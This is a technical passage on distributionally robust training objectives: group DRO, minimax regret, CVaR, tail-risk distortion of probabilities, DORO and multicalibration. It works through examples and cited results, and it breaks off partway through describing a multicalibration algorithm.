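Sagawa and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges if the loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex loss has no local minimum that is worse than the global one. The proof also requires limits on the size of the loss (B_ℓ), of its gradient (B_∇) and of the parameters (B_θ). If one averages the parameters over T steps, the expected distance from the best worst-group loss is then at most

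2m √(10(B_θ²B_∇² + B_ℓ² ln m) / T)

Halving this bound takes four times as many steps. With four groups and all three limits equal to 1, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 15 million steps, though training may reach that level much sooner. Log loss stays within the size limit only if the predictor never gives a probability below some fixed minimum.

Because of the factor m in front, this algorithm needs many examples when there are many groups. To come within ε of the optimum, it needs a number proportional to m² ln m/ε², according to *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023). Any method needs at least on the order of m/ε² examples, and several need only on the order of m ln m/ε², for example by drawing one example from every group at each step. With 50 groups, these methods reduce the number of examples needed for the guarantee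 by a factor of about 50.

Neural network losses are not convex in the network's parameters. For nonconvex losses, general methods guarantee only that training approaches a stationary point, where small parameter changes have no first-order effect on the objective. A stationary point can have a much higher loss than the optimum. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* that this guarantee is too weak even for learning a single neuron from a single group.

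They then gave the first efficient algorithm with a real guarantee for one neuron and K groups, when the labels may contain arbitrary errors. The neuron computes σ(w·x), where x is a vector of d inputs, w is a vector of weights, and σ is a fixed function such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero. If w* is the best possible weight vector for the worst-case objective, the algorithm finds a vector ŵ with

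‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ C · OPT + ε

Here OPT is the squared loss of the best neuron on its worst group, and C is a constant greater than 1. The required number of examples grows roughly as Kd/ε², which matches the best rate for convex problems.

The result depends on strong assumptions about the data. In every group, extreme inputs must be exponentially rare, and the inputs that clearly activate a neuron must vary in every direction, for every possible weight vector. OPT includes unavoidable noise, so the guarantee becomes loose when one group is hard to predict. Cao and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve C = 1 in this setting, even with a single group. Networks with many layers have no comparable guarantee, so developers have to measure the worst-group loss after training.

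### When the worst group is only the noisiest

Group DRO has a more basic problem that even perfect optimization would not fix. It compares groups by their total loss, which includes a noise floor that no model can remove. A group can therefore have the highest loss because the model handles it badly or because its outcomes are uncertain.

Suppose group A consists of questions about fair coin tosses, so its noise floor is 0.69 nats. Group B asks about a type of accident with a true risk of 0.87%, which gives a floor of 0.05 nats. The predictor's loss on B is 0.60 nats, as it would be if it put the risk at 45%, so over 90% of that loss is avoidable. But the loss on A, and therefore the worst-group loss, can't fall below 0.69 nats, so correcting the forecasts for B doesn't improve the objective. The predictor could report any risk from 50% down to about 1 in 10³⁴ for B without raising the worst-group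 loss above that of a perfect forecaster.

Average log loss has a single optimum, the true probabilities, as long as every query has a positive chance of appearing. The true probabilities also minimize the raw worst-group loss, but in this example so does every predictor that is exact on A and keeps B's loss below 0.69. The raw worst-group loss therefore fails Bengio and colleagues' requirement that the Bayesian posterior be the only optimum. A developer who replaced average log loss with raw group DRO to protect rare dangerous queries could remove the penalty for getting them wrong.

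The online algorithm can run into this problem. Suppose the loss on A has reached its floor, the weights are equal and the step size is 1. Each update then multiplies the ratio of B's weight to A's by e^−0.09, or by less if B improves. Summed over all future steps, B's weights equal fewer than eight full-weight steps, however long training lasts. A step size of 0.01 raises this to about 770, which is still few for a long training run.

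*Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (Hastings, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier proposal for choosing between tied solutions. It minimizes the loss of the worst group first, then, among the solutions that still tie, the loss of the second-worst group, and so on. This would correct the forecasts for B. It works less well when the model is too limited to fit every group well, because even a tiny gain on the noisiest group takes priority over a large gain elsewhere. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) gives the example of a group of images from bad cameras. The simple objective amounts to optimizing for that group alone, and performance on all the others may drop to nearly the same level.

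A small calculation by Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, shows such a conflict. A model must use one number to predict two groups under squared loss. Outcomes in the first group always equal 0.1. In the second they are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the best prediction is 0.5 and even that has a loss of 0.25. The model can choose only between 0.3 and 0.6:

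| Prediction | Loss, constant group | Loss, noisy group | Worst loss | Worst excess over the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Group DRO gives 0.6, which lowers the loss on the noisy group by 0.03 and raises the loss on the constant group by 0.21. Minimizing the plain average of the two losses would give 0.3.

### Minimizing the worst excess loss

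Agarwal and Zhang's remedy is to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss that the model could reach on that group alone, L_g*:

min over θ of [ max over g of ( L_g(θ) − L_g* ) ]

They call the difference regret and the method minimax regret optimization. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, point out that this subtraction would make no difference in standard training, because it lowers every model's average loss by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. It matters in a worst-group objective because it can change which group is worst.

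In the example of coins and accidents, the excess losses are 0 for A and 0.55 for B. Starting from equal weights with a step size of 1, one update gives B a weight of 0.48 if it uses the raw losses and 0.63 if it uses the excess losses. With excess losses, B's weight then keeps rising until the forecasts for B improve. The objective also has a single optimum again, provided that the groups depend only on the query and the model can represent the true probabilities, because the worst excess can then reach zero, and it does so only when the predictor gives the true probabilities for every query in every group.

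Agarwal and Zhang proved a guarantee for training on a finite sample when the loss is bounded and doesn't change too abruptly with the prediction. With high probability, the regret on every group is at most the smallest worst-group regret any available model could achieve, plus a sampling error. The main part of that error is roughly proportional to 1/√n_g for a group with n_g examples. The bound uses the largest such error for every group, so one tiny group weakens the guarantee for all of them. A variant that divides each group's regret by an estimate of its sampling error gives better-sampled groups a tighter bound. With squared loss and suitable models, the errors shrink as 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the total number of examples. They also constructed a case in which minimizing the raw worst-group loss cannot improve on the slower rate, because total losses vary more from sample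 to sample than the difference between two models' losses on the same examples.

L_g* is the lowest loss that the chosen kind of model can reach, so it includes any error that such models cannot avoid and can be higher than the noise floor. A predictor too simple to recognize a certain danger can have zero regret on queries about that danger and still give the wrong risk.

Minimizing regret can also lead to a worse compromise. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, three models have these losses:

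| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in group 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second model | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Third model | just over 0.5 | 0.4 | just over 0.5 | just over 0.5 |

Minimax regret picks the second model, even though the third is far better on group 2 and almost as good on group 1. The specialist has zero loss on group 1, and neither compromise model comes close to that, so the tiny difference between their group 1 losses decides the outcome. Raw worst-group loss picks the third model, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice.

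Subtracting floors does not help if the groups depend on the outcome, because such groups distort the reported risk as outcome-dependent weights do. Suppose a developer splits queries with a 5% risk of harm into those that ended in harm and those that didn't. Each group has a floor of zero, since a model that always predicts that group's outcome has no loss there. If a predictor can't tell the groups apart in advance, reporting a risk of p gives losses of −ln p and −ln(1 − p). Minimizing the larger loss gives a p of 50%, ten times the true risk. For a predictor that should report probabilities, the groups must therefore depend on the query and not on what happened afterwards.

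### Estimating each group's floor

Minimizing the worst excess loss requires an estimate of L_g* for every group. Errors in these estimates can bring back the original problem. If the developer sets the floor for coin tosses at 0.49 nats instead of 0.69, group A will always appear to have an excess of at least 0.20. The accident forecasts can then have 0.20 nats of avoidable error without affecting the objective. Setting B's floor 0.20 too high has the same effect. Shifting both estimates by the same amount does no harm, and Konti and colleagues prove more generally that only the spread of the errors matters.

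The direct way to estimate a group's floor is to train a separate model on that group and use its loss. Agarwal and Zhang do this before the main training begins, so the computation required grows with the number of groups. Zhang and colleagues instead train the separate models alongside the main one, so the floor estimates are poor at first but improve as training proceeds. For convex, bounded losses, the remaining error after t rounds is proportional to √(ln m / t), up to further logarithmic factors, which is nearly the best possible rate.

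Konti and colleagues estimate each group's floor by trying several kinds of model, choosing one by cross-validation, and measuring its loss on data held out from both training and model selection. They then subtract a margin for statistical uncertainty, because an estimate that is too high would hide real errors. They evaluated the method on medical data in which the groups had undergone different tests, so some patients were inherently harder to diagnose than others.

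Konti and colleagues' method had a lower worst-group excess loss than the other methods on a US health survey, 0.278 compared with 0.299 to 0.373. They had arranged the survey data so that the estimated floors ranged from 0.25 to 0.32 nats. The method did worse than the others on four small hospital data sets when the hospitals had no tests in common, with 0.219 compared with 0.178 to 0.201. The Swiss data set had only 123 patients, and the safety margin cut its estimated floor from 0.237 to 0.027. The method also includes a new network design, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of subtracting floors. Additional experiments by Konti and colleagues suggest that the subtraction helps when the floors differ and the estimates are reliable.

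Reliable estimates are hardest to get for rare groups. If a group's outcomes are about as uncertain as an event with a 70% chance of happening, measuring its loss with a standard error of 0.01 nats takes about 1,500 held-out examples. With only 10, the standard error is about 0.12 nats. A separate model trained on so few examples would also do badly, and its avoidable errors would count as part of the floor.

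Hastings and colleagues avoid estimating the floors in the case of squared loss. Let Y be the outcome, h the model's prediction and h₀ the true expected outcome. A second model, the adversary, proposes a correction f to each prediction and tries to maximize the average of

2(Y − h)f − f²

The noise in Y averages out because the first term contains Y but not Y². The remaining expression is largest when f = h₀ − h, where it equals the average of (h₀ − h)², the model's squared error excluding noise. If the true chance of rain is 70% and the model gives 90%, the best correction is −0.2 and the maximum is 0.04. Training then minimizes the largest of these maximum values across all groups.

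For squared loss, this is equivalent to minimizing the worst regret, provided the adversary can represent the necessary corrections. In Hastings and colleagues' tests on synthetic data and celebrity photographs, the method performed about as well as existing ones and ran faster. Their result does not carry over directly to log loss, which penalizes underestimating a small risk very differently.

### Group DRO as a search for weights

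Sagawa and colleagues showed that if the loss is convex, a group DRO solution also minimizes the average loss on some mixture of the groups, which is the objective of ordinary weighted training. Słowik and Bottou extended part of this result to the non-convex losses of neural networks. They proved that with finitely many groups, a local minimum of the group DRO objective is a stationary point of the average loss on some mixture, provided each group's loss is differentiable at that point.

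If no mixture had a zero gradient at such a point, some small change to the parameters would lower every group's loss at once. That change would also lower the worst-group loss, so the point could not be a local minimum. The same argument works if one first subtracts a constant from each group's loss, which Słowik and Bottou call a calibration constant, so the result also covers minimax regret.

A stationary point is not necessarily a minimum. They give two loss functions of a single parameter w:

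C₁(w) = tanh(1 + w) + δw²  and  C₂(w) = tanh(1 − w) + δw²

where δ is a very small positive number. The larger of the two is smallest at w = 0. An even mixture also has a zero gradient there, but it has a local maximum, so training on that mixture would move away from the group DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a case in which the best worst-group loss is 0.6 but every choice of fixed weights leads to 1.0. Słowik and Bottou expect this to be rare in very large networks, whose loss surfaces appear nearly flat in most directions. They do not prove it.

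In the other direction, Słowik and Bottou showed that any local minimum of the average loss on a mixture is a local minimum of the worst-group objective for some calibration constants. These constants are the group losses at the solution, so they aren't known before training. Every choice of training data therefore corresponds to some judgment about how much loss is acceptable on each group. They recommend making that judgment openly, by first finding the best achievable loss on each group in isolation. If that loss is unacceptable for some group, group DRO cannot fix it, and the developer needs better data or a better model.

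The usual algorithms lower a weighted average at each step, so they share the weaknesses of importance weights. One is that the weights lose their influence in networks that fit all of their training data. Słowik and Bottou's result also helps explain why the accident forecasts in group B were not corrected. The mixture for a group DRO solution can give some groups zero weight, and in that example the coin tosses get all the weight.

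One way to prevent this is to allow only mixtures in which each of the m groups has a share of at least δ. The objective then becomes

(1 − mδ) × worst-group loss + δ × (L₁ + … + L_m)

If the model can give any answer to any query and the groups depend only on the query, the true probabilities minimize both terms and are the only minimizer of the second. The optimum is therefore unique again, and no estimate of the floors is needed. With two groups and δ = 0.01, removing B's 0.55 nats of excess loss lowers the objective by 0.0055. A predictor whose objective is within ε of the minimum has an excess loss of at most ε/δ on any group, the same limit as for a fixed share δ of the weight.

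## Tail-risk objectives when no groups are named

Group DRO protects only the groups that someone has named. Tail-risk objectives don't require named groups because they train the model on the cases with the highest losses. The developer chooses only how large a share of the data to treat this way.

### Conditional value at risk

The conditional value at risk at level α, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. It is a common measure of risk for investment portfolios. Suppose ten cases have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 1.0 and 3.0. Their average is 0.6. The worst fifth consists of the last two cases, so the CVaR at α = 20% is 2.0. If the tail isn't a whole number of cases, one case is given partial weight. At α = 25% the tail contains two and a half cases, so a case with a loss of 0.4 gets half weight and the CVaR is (3.0 + 1.0 + 0.2)/2.5 = 1.68.

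Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that gives the same number without sorting the cases. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use it in this form:

CVaR = min over η of [ η + (1/α) × average of (loss − η)₊ ]

Here (x)₊ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. With η = 0.4 and α = 20%, the last two cases exceed η by 0.6 and 2.6, which averages 0.32 over all ten cases. Dividing by 0.2 gives 1.6, and adding η gives 2.0. No other η gives a lower value. For example, η = 0 gives 3.0 and η = 2 gives 2.5. A small increase in η raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by that amount times the share of cases above η, divided by α. These changes cancel when the share above η is α, so the best η lies at the edge of the tail. A training procedure can adjust η together with the model's parameters.

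CVaR is also a worst case over reweightings of the data, as Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write it:

CVaR = max over q of (q₁loss₁ + … + qₙlossₙ), with every qᵢ between 0 and 1/(αn) and a sum of 1

No case can have more than 1/α times its normal weight. In the example, this caps each case's weight at 0.5, so the worst reweighting puts half the weight on each of the last two cases, and the result is again 2.0.

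CVaR is a form of DRO. A DRO method guards against a set of distributions, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) calls the ambiguity set. For CVaR, this set contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) derives CVaR and group DRO as special cases of a single, more general problem.

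### Limiting the distance from the data

A developer can limit how far the reweighted data is from the original data overall, instead of capping each weight. Let r be the weight of a case relative to its normal weight, so that r averages 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of r ln r, and the chi-squared divergence is the average of ½(r − 1)². Both are zero when no weight changes. The objective is the highest average loss over all reweightings whose divergence is at most a limit ρ.

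For the chi-squared divergence, Duchi and Namkoong's formula is

min over η of [ η + √(1 + 2ρ) × √(average of (loss − η)₊²) ]

Cases below η have no influence, as with CVaR, but the square makes a case count more the further its loss is above η. For the KL divergence, their general formula simplifies to

min over λ > 0 of [ λρ + λ ln(average of e^(loss/λ)) ]

and the worst-case weights are proportional to e^(loss/λ), so they rise exponentially with the loss. The table applies each objective to the ten cases. The limits, 2 for chi-squared and ln 5 for KL, are the smallest that still include every reweighting CVaR allows at 20%.

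| Objective | Weight on the loss of 3.0 | Weight on the loss of 1.0 | Weight on the other eight cases | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.60 |
| CVaR | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.00 |
| Chi-squared | 68% | 19% | 13% | 2.27 |
| KL | 86% | 4% | 10% | 2.65 |

The last two objectives protect every subpopulation that CVaR protects, but they can put much more weight on a single case. They also work only if very large losses are rare enough. Duchi and Namkoong point out that the KL objective is finite only if the exponential of the loss has a finite average. Log loss does not guarantee this because it has no upper limit.

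### What a low CVaR guarantees

Any set of cases with a share s of at least α has a mean loss no greater than the CVaR. Spreading all the weight evenly over that set makes each member count 1/s times as much as usual, which is within the cap of 1/α. The CVaR is the mean loss under the worst allowed reweighting, so it is at least as large as the set's mean loss. With α = 1%, a CVaR of 0.05 nats limits the mean loss to 0.05 nats on every set that makes up at least 1% of the data, including sets nobody has thought of.

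The guarantee weakens quickly below α. Let a smaller set have a share s and a mean loss E, and add other cases to it until the total share is α. If losses cannot be negative, the enlarged set has a mean loss of at least (s/α)E, and this cannot exceed the CVaR. Therefore

E ≤ (α/s) × CVaR

For a set of one case in a million, with the same α and CVaR, the limit is 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 nats. A predictor could assign a probability of 1 in 10²¹⁷ to an outcome that is certain to occur and still satisfy this limit, so it has almost no practical effect on such a set.

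For such small sets, CVaR is hardly better than the average loss. The worst cases contribute α × CVaR to the average loss, so the limit αCVaR/s is the average loss divided by s, leaving out any loss outside the tail. α therefore sets the smallest share of cases that a set can make up and still be fully protected, so fully protecting a set of one in a million requires an α of one in a million.

### From the tail to the single worst case

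As α approaches zero, the objective approaches the maximum loss. With n training cases, it equals the maximum loss once α is 1/n or less, because the tail then consists of one case. Duchi and Namkoong show that this limit can recover the worst-group solution without group labels. Suppose a model must predict one number for two hidden groups. Their outcomes are scattered equally widely around 0 and 10, and the first group makes up 90% of the data. Minimizing average squared loss gives a prediction of 1. With unlimited data, minimizing CVaR gives a prediction that moves to 5, halfway between the groups, as α shrinks.

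The CVaR at level α depends on only about αn of n examples, so a small α makes it hard to estimate from limited data. With α at one in 100,000 and a million examples, it is an average over ten. Duchi and Namkoong also studied divergences that grow as rᵏ for large weights r. With k = 2, as for chi-squared, the error from finite data shrinks as 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. A smaller k permits more extreme reweightings, and at k = 1.5 the error shrinks only as 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four. They proved that no method can do substantially better, because the worst-case loss can depend on events too rare to appear in the sample.

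Training also takes more computation. For convex losses, coming within ε of the lowest average loss takes on the order of 1/ε² gradient computations. Levy and colleagues reduced the number for CVaR from 1/(α²ε²) to 1/(αε²) and proved that 1/(αε²) is the best possible in general, up to logarithmic factors. At α = 1%, that is 100 times as many as ordinary training needs. Their simplest method draws a batch, finds its worst fraction α and trains on those cases. On average, the CVaR of a batch of n cases underestimates the true CVaR by up to an amount proportional to 1/√(αn). If α is one in 100,000 and the batch holds 1,000 cases, the method trains on only the case with the highest loss in each batch, which usually isn't from the true tail.

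*Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) made it practical to minimize the maximum loss itself for some classification tasks. Its algorithm keeps a weight for every training case. Half the time it draws a case uniformly, and otherwise it draws one in proportion to the weights. It trains on that case and raises the case's weight if the model got it wrong. If the underlying learner makes at most C mistakes on any sequence of cases, the algorithm needs about n + C steps, up to logarithmic factors, to classify all n cases correctly, whereas ordinary random sampling needs on the order of nC.

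Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler tested the new algorithm on a network that had to decide whether a small image showed a face. It classified every training image correctly after 30 passes through the data, while ordinary training still had an error of 0.13% after 14,000 passes. On new images, the error was 0.14% with the new algorithm and 0.35% with ordinary training. But they had first trained another network and discarded all the images it misclassified, so a perfect solution existed and the data probably contained few wrong labels.

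They also explain how a handful of rare cases can be enough. A network can learn what eyes and noses look like from ordinary images, so it needs the rare ones, such as a watermelon with eye-like marks, only to learn which of these features a face requires. In their example, 16 rules fit the ordinary images, and each of the 15 wrong ones fails on at least an eighth of the rare images. The probability that a given wrong rule gets 50 random rare images right is at most (7/8)⁵⁰, or 0.13%, so the chance that any of the 15 does is below 2%. A low maximum loss would force the network to get those 50 images right, whereas a low average loss wouldn't. The maximum covers only cases in the training set, and searching for bad inputs outside it is a separate task.

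### How tail risk distorts probabilities

CVaR covers every set of cases with a share of at least α, including sets defined by the outcome, and this is a serious defect for a predictor that reports probabilities. Suppose every case asks about an event with a true probability of 0.9, and α = 0.1. If the predictor reports a p above 0.5, its log loss is higher when the event doesn't happen. The worst tenth of cases is then exactly those in which the event didn't happen, and the CVaR is −ln(1 − p). Lowering p reduces the CVaR until p reaches 0.5. Below 0.5, the worst tenth consists of cases in which the event did happen, and the CVaR rises again, so the predictor minimizes it by reporting 0.5 instead of 0.9.

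The best report is therefore 0.5, which has a CVaR of 0.69 nats, compared with 2.30 nats for reporting the true probability. Under ordinary log loss, reporting 0.5 gives an expected loss 0.37 nats higher than reporting the true probability.

The same reasoning works for other values. The worst reweighting can make the less likely outcome up to 1/α times as common, and it does so until the two outcomes are equally likely. If m is the true probability of the less likely outcome,

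reported probability = the smaller of m/α and ½

A true risk of 1% becomes 10% at α = 10%, and 50% at α = 2% or below. The objective causes this distortion by automatically setting importance weights that depend on the outcome. In a data set with many kinds of query, the tail is drawn from the surprising outcomes of all of them, so the size of the distortion on one query depends on the others.

### Taking the worst case over queries only

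Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, avoid this distortion by changing the order of the two steps. They first average the loss over the possible outcomes of each query, and then take the worst fraction α of queries:

min over η of [ η + (1/α) × average over queries of (expected loss on the query − η)₊ ]

The reweighting can now make a query more common but cannot change how often each of its outcomes occurs. The example above has only one kind of query, so the objective equals its expected log loss and the best report is again 0.9. The true probabilities always minimize this objective, but as in group DRO, they may not be the only minimizer, because queries with noisy outcomes can fill the tail. Subtracting noise floors would again solve this, but it would require estimating the floor for every query.

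Duchi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a line through the origin fitted to two groups. In the larger group, which makes up 85% of the data, x is positive and y equals x plus a lot of noise. In the smaller group, x is negative and y equals −x exactly. Ordinary training gives a slope of 1, which suits the larger group, but the best compromise between the groups is a slope near 0. CVaR over individual cases concentrates on noisy points from the larger group, while CVaR over queries concentrates on the smaller group.

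The difficulty is that nobody observes an expected loss. Most queries appear once, with one outcome. If developers can collect m outcomes for each of n queries, for instance by asking several people to label the same image, the error in estimating the objective for a given model is at most proportional to

(1/α) × 1/√(the smaller of m and n)

This bound is therefore no better for a million queries with four labels each than for four queries with four labels each. Without repeated outcomes, Duchi and colleagues assume that similar queries have similar expected losses, and they require the reweighting to vary smoothly from one query to the next. With 50 input variables, the guaranteed error then shrinks at best as n^(−1/51), so halving it could take 2⁵¹ times as much data. The method performed much better than the bound in their tests on text similarity and recidivism, and they conjecture that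 the bound is too pessimistic. The method still needs a sensible measure of how similar two queries are.

### Users who leave a service

Early interest in tail risk for machine learning came partly from concerns about fairness. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studied services that retrain on their users' data. If a speech recognizer works badly for people with one accent, some of them stop using it. The next version is trained on less of their data and works even worse for them, so more of them leave.

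In one simulation, two groups started with the same number of users and nearly the same accuracy. Small random differences between them grew under standard training, and after 500 rounds one group had almost disappeared. Training with the chi-squared objective, which used no group labels and assumed a minimum group share of 20%, kept accuracy for the smaller group at about 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues then trained simple autocomplete models on 366,361 tweets, some in African-American English and some in Standard American English. Paid participants typed tweets with the help of these models, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and reported whether they would keep using the system. For the minority dialect, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 under standard training to 4.0 under the chi-squared objective, and retention rose from 0.70 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for the majority. The researchers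 used the participants' answers to simulate how the user base would develop, but did not test the feedback loop by running the service over time.

The bound is tightest when everyone in a group has about the same loss. If a group has a low average loss but a few very high ones, the objective can put its weight on those few and give too little to a group with a higher average loss. Partly for this reason, Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions.

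### When the objective changes nothing

In classification, optimizing for the worst case over reweightings of the data can produce the same classifier as minimizing average error. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved this for divergence-based objectives in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, and CVaR is the simplest example. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct label, the CVaR is the error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. At α = 10%, an error rate of 2% gives a CVaR of 0.2, and an error rate of 3% gives 0.3. CVaR therefore ranks the two classifiers in the same order as average error does, regardless of which group the errors fall on.

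Hu and colleagues found a similar result for the smoother losses used to train networks, such as log loss. If the model can represent any function and has unlimited data, a solution of the robust problem gives the same labels as the best classifier for the original data. This fits the example of the event with a probability of 0.9, where tail risk moved the report towards 0.5 but not past it. The less likely outcome never got the higher reported probability.

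Hu and colleagues proved a weaker result for limited models and finite data. In binary classification, every stationary point of the robust objective is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily. The steeper loss can change the classifier, but it also makes training more sensitive to outliers. They tested linear models on eight data sets, and the KL objective gave a higher average error than ordinary training on all eight. Its error under the worst-case reweighting of the classes was clearly lower on only two. They proposed letting only the shares of named groups change, which reduced this worst-case error on seven of the eight.

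Duchi and Namkoong had more success with a linear classifier trained on a network's features. They mixed typewritten digits into a training set of handwritten ones. When 10% of the images were typewritten, the chi-squared objective reduced the error on new typewritten digits from 2.1% to 0.6%. When 0.1% were typewritten, it reduced the error only from 12.1% to 10.4%. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. These gains are consistent with the theorems of Hu and colleagues, because a linear classifier that cannot fit both kinds of digit perfectly has to trade errors on one against errors on the other, and a steeper loss changes that tradeoff. The objective matters most when the model falls short of the optimum, as is also true of importance weights.

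### Wrong labels in the tail

A predictor that gives the true answer a probability of 99.9% has a loss of 6.9 nats if the label is wrong, so mislabelled examples collect in the tail. If 0.5% of labels are wrong and α = 1%, mislabelled examples can make up half of the tail that the model trains on. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler note that a single outlier can make the solution meaningless when the objective is the maximum loss.

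Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, tested this on data about whether defendants reoffend within two years. CVaR and chi-squared training gave lower and less stable accuracy than ordinary training. After the researchers removed the 1,000 worst-fitting of 5,049 examples, both methods became accurate and stable. Removing the hardest fifth of the data makes any task easier, so that result alone would be weak evidence. But when they randomly flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got only slightly worse, while the two robust methods got much worse.

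Their remedy, DORO, discards the fraction ε of each batch with the highest losses and applies the tail objective to the rest. With a batch of 1,000, ε = 1% and α = 10%, it drops the 10 worst cases and trains on the next 99. They compared accuracy on the worst of several overlapping groups in three tasks:

| Task | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
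| Blond hair in celebrity photographs | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| Toxic online comments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The gain is large only for the photographs. CVaR without the filter also reduced average accuracy there, from 95.0% to 82.8%.

These results still depended on group labels, which Zhai and colleagues used to choose the best version of each model on validation data. None of the methods they tried for choosing without labels was satisfactory. The best α was also much larger than the theory suggests. The smallest group made up about 0.8% of the photographs, but DORO worked best with α = 25%. At that level, the guarantee for the smallest group is about 31 times looser than the CVaR.

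*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to a Bayesian form of DRO. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticizes DORO, pointing out that its training algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even to estimate an average from contaminated data.

The filter also weakens the protection of rare cases. Zhai and colleagues proved that the worst-group loss is at most the larger of two numbers. One is three times the DORO objective, and the other is

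(3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε))

where σ is a limit on the root-mean-square loss. With σ = 1 nat, α = 1% and ε = 0.5%, the second number is 21 nats, however well training goes. The filter uses only the size of the loss, so it cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on a dangerous query that the predictor gets badly wrong. If such queries make up one case in 100,000 and have the highest losses, a filter that discards 0.5% of every batch removes them all.

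## Protecting every group that a simple rule can pick out

Group DRO protects the groups on a list, while CVaR protects every set above a minimum share, including sets defined by their outcomes. A developer can aim between the two by choosing a class of simple rules and protecting every group that a rule in the class picks out. Each rule depends only on the query, for example "the plant is beside a river and opened before 1980". With 30 yes-or-no features, 438,480 rules combine four of them, and every plant satisfies 27,405 of these rules, so the groups overlap heavily.

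Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues developed this idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) out of concern about discrimination. A lender's model might give everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan, even though the data would let it identify the reliable borrowers. Their guarantee limits bias rather than loss, where bias is the difference between a group's average prediction and its average true probability. Most methods of this kind correct the outputs of a trained model instead of changing how it is trained.

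### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Let xᵢ be the prediction for case i, pᵢ its true probability given the available information, and α a tolerance. A predictor is accurate in expectation on a group S if

|average over S of (xᵢ − pᵢ)| ≤ α

Multiaccuracy requires a predictor to have no average bias on any group in the class, but it still allows large errors that cancel. For example, on a group of fair coin tosses, a predictor that gives a 0% chance of heads for half of the tosses and 100% for the rest has no average bias.

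Multicalibration prevents this by checking each prediction level separately. Let S_v be the members of S whose prediction is v. The predictor is α-calibrated on S if, after leaving out at most a fraction α of S,

|v − average over S_v of pᵢ| ≤ α for every v

A predictor is α-multicalibrated if this holds for every group in the class. The definition allows some cases to be left out because a level with very few members is hard to measure.

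Suppose a predictor gives each of 4,000 industrial plants a 10% risk of an accident:

| Plants | Number | Predicted risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer, inland | 1,000 | 10% | 2% |
| Older, inland | 1,000 | 10% | 8% |
| Newer, riverside | 1,000 | 10% | 8% |
| Older, riverside | 1,000 | 10% | 22% |
| All older plants | 2,000 | 10% | 15% |
| All riverside plants | 2,000 | 10% | 15% |
| All plants | 4,000 | 10% | 10% |

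The predictor is perfectly calibrated overall, but it understates the risk by 5 percentage points for older plants and for riverside plants, and by 12 points for plants that are both.

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) describes a linear regression that achieves multiaccuracy in one step by adding a fixed amount for each group a case belongs to. With older plants, riverside plants and all plants as the groups, it predicts risks of 0%, 10%, 10% and 20% in the first four rows. The average prediction is now right for every group. But newer inland plants have a true risk of 2% and a predicted risk of zero, so the expected log loss is infinite. Multicalibration with a tolerance below 2 percentage points rules out that prediction.

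A tolerance of 1 percentage point would still let a predictor estimate a real 1% risk as zero. For rare outcomes, the tolerance therefore has to be much smaller than the risk.

Bias has the advantage of having no noise floor, so nobody has to estimate one for each group. In the earlier example of coins and accidents, a forecast of 50% for a coin toss has zero bias, while a forecast of 45% for a 0.87% risk has a bias of 44 points, so the accident forecasts stand out at once. The true probabilities also satisfy multicalibration for every class of groups, so requiring it does not distort them as CVaR does. However, a multicalibrated predictor can still give the same risk to cases whose true risks differ if no rule in the class separates them.

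### Search, correct, repeat

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues starts by predicting 50% for every case, though it can also start from an existing model. It then repeats three steps:

1. Search for a group and a prediction level where the average prediction differs from the average outcome by more than the tolerance, ignoring combinations with too few cases.
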